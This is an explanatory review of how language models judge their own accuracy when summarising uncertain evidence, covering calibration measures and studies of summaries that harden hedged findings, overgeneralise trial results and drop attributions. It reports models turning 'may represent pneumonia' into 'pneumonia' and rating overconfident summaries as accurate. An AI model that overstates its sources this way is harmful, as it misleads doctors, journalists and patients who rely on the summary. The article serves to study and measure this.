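# How reliably language models judge their own accuracy when summarising uncertain evidence

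## Accuracy, certainty and confidence in a summary

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. Summarising is one of its main uses. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists scientific articles, news and medical reports among the texts people now give these models to shorten or reword. Much of this material is tentative. For example, a radiologist may only suspect an illness, or two trials of the same drug may give opposite results. A model can turn such material into fluent text that sounds more certain than its sources and then, if asked, rate that text as highly accurate.

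Anyone judging a summary of uncertain evidence needs to check whether it matches its source (the document or documents the model summarised) and whether it keeps the source's degree of certainty. If the model also gives a figure for its own reliability, they need to check whether that figure agrees with how often the model is right. People use the word "accurate" for all three, but a summary can do well on one and badly on the others.

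### How a model writes a summary and rates it

The user supplies the source and an instruction, say "summarise this report in two sentences". The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model starts again with that token added to the text. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that this produces a fresh set of probabilities at every step and no single one for the finished text. One can, however, multiply the steps together. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the probability of an output y of n tokens, for an input x, as a product:

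p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability a model assigns to a summary measures how predictable the wording is, and predictable wording can still be wrong. A summary of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a probability of only about 13% as a whole, even if it contains no errors. Researchers often take the nth root of this probability, where n is the number of tokens, to compare texts of different lengths. The model also divides probability between phrasings such as "pneumonia is present" and "there is pneumonia", though a doctor would act on both in the same way.

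A user can also get a confidence score by asking the model for one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares requests for a percentage, a choice from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", and a true-or-false verdict whose token probability serves as the score. The percentage or phrase the model gives is its self-reported confidence. The model generates it one token at a time, as it generated the summary, so "95%" is also predicted text. Hedging or declining to answer gives a reader some indication of confidence too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals can disagree within one model, whose token probabilities may track its errors well while its stated percentages do not, or the other way round. Readers normally see only the text, not the token probabilities.

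Scoring each claim on a page separately is more useful than giving the whole page one score, because it shows where the problems are. A claim here is a statement that someone can check by itself.

### Where the doubt sits in a source

A source's certainty is most visible in its hedges, the words and phrases that mark doubt. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, worked with 1,473 chest X-ray reports, in which the most common hedges were "or", "likely", "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded". "Or" is easy to overlook as a hedge because it is only a conjunction. Context changes the strength of a hedge, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" do not convey quite the same certainty. Earlier researchers asked experts to put numbers on such phrases and found that radiologists read them very differently. Readers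 therefore have to estimate how certain a source is, and they will disagree about the estimate.

Radiologists also use "hedging" as a criticism. *The rules of actionable reporting* defines it as evasion and distinguishes it from the proper expression of uncertainty, which radiology needs because its reasoning is probabilistic. A summariser cannot tell from the phrase "cannot be excluded" alone whether the writer was worried about the patient or about a lawsuit, so the safe course is to keep the phrase.

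A sentence can leave a claim uncertain without using a hedge such as "may". *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) gives two examples. "He believes that the Earth is flat" commits the writer to nothing about the Earth, and "We examined the role of NF-Kappa B in protein activation" describes an inquiry without giving a result. A summary that says NF-Kappa B plays a role in protein activation is more certain than its source, even though it has not removed a hedge.

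Numerical results can also be uncertain. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The pooled result was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Whether that interval is too wide depends on the claim. It clearly supports "corticosteroids reduce deaths", because the whole interval is on the side of benefit. It gives weaker support to "corticosteroids prevent at least ten deaths per 1,000", because it extends down to six. A summary that gives only the best estimate of 29 leaves readers unable to judge how well the evidence supports either claim.

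When there are several documents, each can be confident on its own while the uncertainty comes from disagreement between them. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) explains inconsistency using a hypothetical set of trials in which two show a treatment cutting risk by more than half and two others show it raising risk by 17% and 25%. Even a faultless summary of any one of these trials could mislead.

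Evidence can also be uncertain because information is missing. A radiologist may record "congestive heart failure" and leave out the enlarged heart that often goes with it, and Rabaey and colleagues note that a reader often cannot tell whether an unmentioned finding was absent or just unrecorded. Whole studies can be missing too, because positive results are published more often and faster than negative or inconclusive ones. *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, a plan for a review of studies, lists this among the reasons to trust evidence less. Wording can be ambiguous as well. If a note reads "the mother reported that her pain had returned", the pain may be the mother's or her daughter's.

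### Accurate to what?

A chest X-ray report contains the sentence "Opacity may represent pneumonia; atelectasis cannot be excluded." An opacity is a pale patch where the image should be dark, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, which can look much like pneumonia. A model summarises the sentence as "pneumonia", and later tests confirm that the patient has pneumonia.

The summary is true but unfaithful, because the radiologist had not made a diagnosis. A faithful summary conveys what the source contains, whether or not the source is right, so "Possible pneumonia, atelectasis not excluded" would have been faithful even if the patient had turned out to have a tumour.

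Maynez, Narayan and colleagues made this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They called any content that the document does not support a hallucination, and a factual hallucination if it is correct. In their example, a model summarising a news article on the London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. They considered such additions acceptable when they make a better summary that fits the document and the relevant background knowledge, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Their position seems reasonable for a news story but is much harder to defend for an X-ray report, since a doctor who reads "pneumonia" will take it as the radiologist's finding and may skip the test that would have distinguished the two conditions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies a stricter standard,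 instructing annotators to count a summary as faithful when it keeps the document's claim at its original strength, even if the claim is false.

"Pneumonia" leaves out both the alternative diagnosis and the "may". A summary can also leave out just one of these. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) contains a sample chest X-ray report whose findings section mentions an opacification that "may represent focal consolidation or atelectasis". In the impression, the short conclusion at the end, the same opacification "may represent pneumonia", which keeps the hedge but drops the alternative. A summary reading "pneumonia and atelectasis" would include both diagnoses but drop the hedge.

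Some evaluation schemes therefore mark certainty by itself. For summaries of radiology findings, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) has one standard under which the findings must support every statement, and another under which possible findings must stay qualified and definite ones definite. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist question on whether the summary has raised a hypothesis to the status of an established fact. Belem and colleagues call a change of this sort certainty distortion, and define it for a pair of texts as a difference:

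δ = c(summary) − c(source)

Here c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. If we assign the X-ray sentence a certainty of about 0.5 (a reasonable guess) and "pneumonia" a certainty of 1, then δ is +0.5. A negative δ means that the summary is more tentative than its source, which is also a distortion.

A vendor that advertises "95% accurate" summaries could mean that the source supports 95% of the claims, that 95% are true of the patient, or that 95% are stated with the right degree of certainty. The claim "pneumonia" is true of the patient, but the source doesn't support it and it is stated with the wrong degree of certainty. It also matters whether the figure counts claims or whole summaries. If each claim in a ten-claim summary has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, only about 60% of summaries contain no errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

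In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment plans (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its accuracy claims were false or misleading. For five years, whenever the company advertises such a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. The rate depends on how the company defines "severe". Changing "may represent pneumonia" to "pneumonia" could count as a severe hallucination, a mild one or none at all.

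### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are right, so that 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are right. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, and it depends on what counts as "right". Suppose a hundred reports contain the same uncertain sentence about an X-ray, and a model summarises each as "pneumonia" with 70% confidence. If seventy of the patients prove to have pneumonia, the model is perfectly calibrated when judged by the patients' actual conditions, but all hundred summaries are wrong when judged by what the reports said.

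(The vocabulary is unsettled. *The Missing Coefficients* uses "calibrated" for a summary that keeps the source's certainty, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for wording that matches the model's own internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Neither is calibration in the statistical sense.)

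The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins each 10 percentage points wide, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of claims, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are right, and confₘ their average confidence. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each claim, pᵢ, and the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

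Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Discrimination is the separate ability to rank right claims above wrong ones, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties earn half credit.

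In a hypothetical summary of ten claims, eight are right and two are wrong. Model A rates every claim as 95% likely to be right. Model B rates the right ones at 90% and the wrong ones at 50%. Model C rates every claim at 80%.

| | Right claims (8) | Wrong claims (2) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.058 | 1 |
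| Model C | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

All ten of A's claims fall in one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0.15. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.1825. Pairing each of the eight right claims with each of the two wrong ones gives sixteen pairs, and A's confidence is the same for both claims in every pair. B's claims fall in two bins. Its confidence is 0.10 too low on the eight claims in the upper bin and 0.50 too high on the two in the lower bin, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.10² + 2 × 0.50²) / 10 = 0.058, and its confidence is higher for the right claim in all sixteen pairs.

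A has a better ECE than B, but a reviewer should still prefer B. A reviewer with time to check only two claims would check the two that B rated at 50%, and would find both errors. A's ratings don't show which claims to check, and two claims picked at random would contain 0.4 errors on average. C is the degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of, because its ratings are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which claims to doubt.

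B's faults are also easier to repair. Enough past cases would show that the claims B scores at 90% are right and those it scores at 50% are wrong. Changing those scores to 100% and 0% would bring both ECE and Brier score to zero. Relabelling A's scores can only turn A into C, because A gives every claim the same score and relabelling cannot separate them.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list among its limits. If all ten of B's claims go into one bin, average confidence is 82% and accuracy is 80%. B's ECE then falls from 0.18 to 0.02, which is better than A's, although no rating has changed. The Brier score doesn't depend on bins and measures both calibration and discrimination, but it combines them in one number. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. A model that rated the right claims at 99% and the wrong ones at 98% would score a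 perfect 1, even though few readers would check a claim marked 98%.

### The model's ignorance and the doubt in the evidence

A low confidence score can have two causes. The model may lack knowledge that more training or a look-up could provide, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Or the material itself may leave the matter open. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and further training does not remove it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that a model with the knowledge it needs can still produce several valid answers because the question is ambiguous.

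In the X-ray sentence, the doubt about pneumonia comes from the evidence. Even an expert radiologist could not settle it from that sentence alone. A model with a poor grasp of medical language might add further uncertainty, for instance about whether atelectasis is a kind of infection. Better training would remove that added uncertainty but should not remove the doubt about pneumonia. If anything, a more capable model should be more confident that the report leaves the diagnosis open.

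One confidence figure is therefore not enough for a summary of uncertain evidence. Suppose a model accurately summarises a medical report as "Possible pneumonia, atelectasis not excluded". The right confidence that the summary matches the report is near 100%, but the right confidence that the patient has pneumonia may be 50% or 60%. A model asked only "how confident are you?" could reasonably give either figure. A reader who sees 55% beside the summary may think the summary is bad, and one who sees 98% may think the patient definitely has pneumonia.

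Standard calibration measures do not distinguish doubt caused by ambiguous input from doubt caused by a model's lack of knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a model should abstain in the first case, and retrieve information or be trained further in the second. However, when the evidence leaves a question open, a summariser should report that it is open instead of abstaining, because the reader needs to know this.

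The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what is known. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state. The X-ray is similar, since a further scan might settle the diagnosis. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) think the two-way split is too coarse for language models and propose three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the software picks tokens. They concede that these overlap in practice.

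The rough division is easier to defend for a summary than for an open question, because the source is fixed. Any doubt that remains after a careful specialist has read the same document comes from the evidence.

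## How summaries make tentative claims firmer

Tests of language models have found three common ways that their summaries lose the uncertainty in a source. A model may drop a hedge, so that "may" becomes "is". It may turn a result from one group of patients into a statement about patients in general, without removing any hedge. Or it may repeat an opinion without saying whose it is, so that the opinion reads as fact. The evidence on hedges and scope comes from thousands of model outputs, but the main test of lost attribution used forty outputs, which one person checked.

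### Hedges that disappear

One paper in Belem and colleagues' test material suggested that, if a birth is a happy event, the happiness "may be strongest" the first time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, paraphrased this as "is strongest". Other changes were less obvious. One paper concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in elderly women, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote that the regimen "significantly reduced" it. The original had no "may" to delete, but the paraphrase still turned an expected benefit into a measured one.

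To count such changes, Belem and colleagues needed to estimate δ, the difference in certainty between a rewritten text and its source. Existing classifiers, which score each text separately, were not sensitive enough. One gave a score of 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence whose findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to a version whose findings "strongly support" the same idea.

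They therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts, labelled Text A and Text B, without telling it which was the original. It chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The order of the texts can affect a model's answer, so they ran each pair twice, in opposite orders. If both answers picked the same text but differed in strength, they used the milder one, and if the answers picked different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites judged firmer or weaker than the source by any noticeable amount.

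The researchers then checked the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, against 129 human annotators, each of whom compared 20 of the same sort of pairs. The annotators disagreed a good deal, with an agreement score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' average view, while a typical annotator's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a better guide to the average reader's view than one randomly chosen reader is, which makes it useful, though a single reader is a weak standard of comparison.

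A separate trial of a simpler version of the judge, with only three possible answers, gives some idea of how often the judge is wrong. It correctly identified 91 of 100 pairs in which the researchers had made the second text firmer, and 99 of 100 in which they had made it weaker. But it also reported changes in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, and nine of those were increases. People also found it hard to agree on those pairs. Some of the distortion in the results below is probably similar noise, which slightly favours increases.

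The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and rewrote it as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and simplified it for a patient. The table gives the share of rewrites in which certainty changed in either direction.

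| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news rewrite | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

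Most of the models made text firmer 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it more tentative. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which did both about equally often on the scientific findings. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano made claims firmer three times as often as it made them more tentative, while Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

This imbalance could arise simply because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than weaker. To check, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the most certain sentences.

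Most of the shifts are small. If only the "clearly" firmer or weaker answers count, the rate for news rewrites falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still make claims clearly firmer more often than clearly weaker. The best of the older classifiers also gives lower figures than the GPT-5.4 mini judge, at 25–36% for paraphrased science and 6–13% for paraphrased X-ray sentences. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the threshold, more so than the tendency towards firmness does.

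The news figures also need to be read with the prompt in mind, because asking a model to write like a *New York Times* journalist is partly asking for confident prose. Two of the models with the highest rates tended to open with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". Human journalists also change how certain findings sound. The same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of the real news sentences that matched these findings, well below the lowest rate for any of the five models, although the journalists had worked under different conditions and may have known more than the one sentence the models were given. Shortening explains part of the effect, because hedges are easy to cut, but it can't explain all of it. Even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models raised the certainty about half the time.

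#### Repeated rewriting, larger models and better prompts

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase, but for X-ray sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences firmer after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became weaker hardly changed. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", though each step looks like a minor error at most. The X-ray sources had about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, which left more for later paraphrases to weaken, but the researchers offer this only as a possible reason for the continued change.

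These were mostly small, cheap models, so the researchers repeated two of the tasks with larger ones from the same companies, which did better in some cases. In news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It did not fall for OpenAI's models, with 44.3% for GPT-5.4 nano and 46.1% for the full GPT-5.4. On X-ray paraphrases, Claude hardly improved, going from 29.1% to 27.4%.

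The total does not show that OpenAI's rewrites shifted towards caution. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of its news rewrites firmer, which leaves 31% that it made more tentative. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 49.9% firmer and about 20% more tentative. A large model can therefore also be too cautious, and a user who corrects every model for overconfidence would make GPT-5.4's science news worse.

A plain instruction has a similar limit. The researchers added three sentences to the prompts for the scientific tasks, asking the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". Together, the three sentences cut the average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The request about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, which the other two had not done. About four rewrites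 in ten still had the wrong degree of certainty, and because the errors now went in both directions about equally often, a reader could no longer guess whether a given rewrite was too certain or too tentative.

#### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, since people usually ask for summaries of documents rather than sentences. The models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarised them in one sentence, and paraphrased or simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched claims or sentences in the output to their counterparts in the source, then compared their certainty. Certainty changed much less often than in the single-sentence test, in 15% to 25% of matched claims for abstracts and 2% to 5% of matched sentences for X-ray reports. In abstracts, increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases, a greater imbalance than for single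 sentences. In X-ray reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

Part of the drop comes from the difference in material. Half of the X-ray sentences in the earlier test were chosen because they sounded uncertain, whereas most sentences in a full report are plain descriptions such as "the right lung is clear". The rates also count single claims, and a reader receives several at once. If a model changes the certainty of 20% of claims, and the changes are independent, an abstract with four claims has a 59% chance of containing at least one changed claim. At 3% per sentence, the chance for a six-sentence X-ray report is 17%. The rates do not count claims that the summary leaves out.

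The researchers call these results initial evidence because they have not validated the whole-document judge against people. They tested the X-ray version on 160 pairs whose direction of change they knew, but they had used the same pairs to improve its instructions. They did not run even that check on the version for abstracts. The figures closest to everyday use are therefore the least secure. They support the conclusion that the problem is less frequent in whole documents than in single sentences, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

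### Findings that outgrow their study

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The original had no hedge to remove, but the summary left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, so readers can't tell that the claim rests on one trial.

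Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two people coded each text. As a check, a third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first two.

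A conclusion counted as generalised if it had at least one of three features. The first was a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "75%", for example "parental warmth is protective". The second was a change from past to present tense, as when a trial's finding that coffee "did not result in" extra heartbeats becomes a claim that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The third was a recommendation where the source had only described a result. One abstract said that transcatheter arterialisation, a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb, "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option", which the coders classed as a recommendation.

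Six of the ten models, all except GPT-3.5 and the three versions of Claude, produced generalised conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. The researchers tested the newer models on only the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one, first with a simple request and then with one that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

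| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 of 100 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude, and across all the abstract summaries it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this, and they note the risk of reading human psychology into software. Alternatively, the models may have treated "accurate" as meaning true of the world, and so written conclusions in the style of established knowledge. There is little evidence yet for either explanation. Asking a model for accuracy is not the same as asking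 it to preserve the limits on a study's findings.

For 100 of the medical articles, the researchers also had summaries by the experts who write *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as chatbots being "five times more likely" to oversimplify. This is a common way of reading an odds ratio, but it overstates the difference when the outcome is frequent. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so they rise steeply as the share of cases with the feature approaches 100%. For example, Llama 3.3's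 odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but in the table above it produced generalised conclusions 89 times where the abstracts had 20, which is about four and a half times as often.

The experts also set a high standard for comparison. They write for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to promote a finding, might have done worse.

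#### Is a general phrasing an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch accepts that the study measures something real but thinks it is premature to call it a fault. He points out that the coding penalises any step beyond the wording of the abstract, whether or not the evidence supports that step. Abstracts in elite medical journals are deliberately brief and defensive. Scientists generalise further in their discussion sections, where they explain what a result might mean, and readers often want a summary to do some of that explaining. On this view, the study shows that summaries depart from the text, but its coding cannot distinguish an exaggeration from a fair inference.

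Peters and Chin-Yee had already conceded part of this. They accept that general statements are a normal part of science when the evidence supports them, and they did not assess whether it did. They reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text has asked for what it claims, and that its writers may have had good reason to avoid a broader claim. Peters told Live Science that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until one realises that it has "changed the meaning of the original research".

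Both sides can find support in the study's examples. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". This counts as an overgeneralisation, but few readers would be misled by it. The dulaglutide summary counts the same, although a doctor could prescribe the drug based on it. Grawitch is right that counting both cases in one rate shows how often models depart from the source's wording, and sets an upper limit on how often they mislead. That doesn't entitle the summariser to decide which inferences are fair, because a model that has read only the abstract lacks most of what it would need to judge.

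Grawitch's claim that abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper is open to doubt. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly full articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstract and the conclusion tended to make the stronger claims. Grawitch was thinking mainly of the social sciences, so both may be right about their own fields, but Peters and Chin-Yee worked mostly with medicine, where Thelwall's finding is more relevant. Thelwall measured how strong the claims were, not how broad, and relied on a model to do it. If the pattern is real, a summary that matches the abstract can still be firmer than the full paper.

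Some abstracts may also be losing hedges before they are summarised. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after the arrival of language models, shows that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in abstracts, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. This is consistent with researchers using language models to polish their prose but does not prove it, and other fields may differ.

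#### Newer models

All the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested have been replaced, and no one appears to have published a repeat of their summary test on models from 2026. The nearest follow-up asked models to rate wording instead of producing it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with each conclusion worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. On a five-point scale of how widely the generic versions apply, psychologists rated them 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.5 points higher. Both models also rated the conclusions as more credible than laypeople did.

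People and models then chose the best wording for a significant finding of medium size. Among the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of runs, on the grounds that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did, although a different version of it had been among the worst at summarising in the earlier study. This mismatch is a reason not to infer how a model summarises from the wording it chooses when asked.

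Other evidence is more favourable to recent models. Grawitch ran the three original prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the source, and did not reliably get the same generalisations. He tested only one article and presents the result as an anecdote. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano produced two and seven respectively. The models were answering specific questions about a paper's evidence, which may leave less room to overstate the findings than an open request to summarise. In most of their answers, the larger models also left out something the experts had included, and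 omitting a detail can broaden a claim just as getting one wrong can.

The two largest studies conflict on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20% at zero, mostly through firmer wording. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be correct. A user who sets the temperature to zero to keep a claim's scope narrow might still lose some of its hedges.

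### Opinions that turn into facts

A claim can also become firmer when a summary drops its attribution. Shortening "The senator said the app endangers children" to "The app endangers children" makes the claim firmer, even if the senator was completely sure of it.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, looked for errors that would matter to a journalist. They collected 300 documents about the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers). They asked three tools five questions, which ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to detailed questions about particular court cases. The tools were ChatGPT running GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Each tool answered all five questions with 10, 100 and 300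 documents, except ChatGPT, which could take no more than 100, giving 40 answers in total.

Twelve of the 40 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Invented names and numbers were rare. More often the tools added an interpretation the documents did not support, such as the claim that an article was "written for a general audience", or they dropped the attribution. A senator's opinion at a hearing became an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers, and worries quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. Sometimes the tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" but did not say who held the view. That does not help a reporter, who needs to know whether the view belongs to a judge, a lobbyist or the company itself.

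The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. With 12 errors in 40 answers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, and NotebookLM's advantage is based on only 15 answers, two of them faulty. Telling a fair interpretation from an unsupported one takes judgement, but one researcher did all the marking, so the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed. It also doesn't count lost attributions separately. Hagar and colleagues say that the results point to types of error and do not establish precise rates.

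A much larger study suggests that the problem is real but not the most common one. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Among other things, they assessed whether the answers clearly distinguished opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most frequent were with sourcing (31%), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), so no more than 14% of answers had a significant problem with confusing opinion and fact. In one of these, Gemini stated that a gesture by Elon Musk was part of his appeals to white supremacists and other groups. It cited a Wikipedia page that attributed this view to "some media outlets", but the answer left out that attribution.

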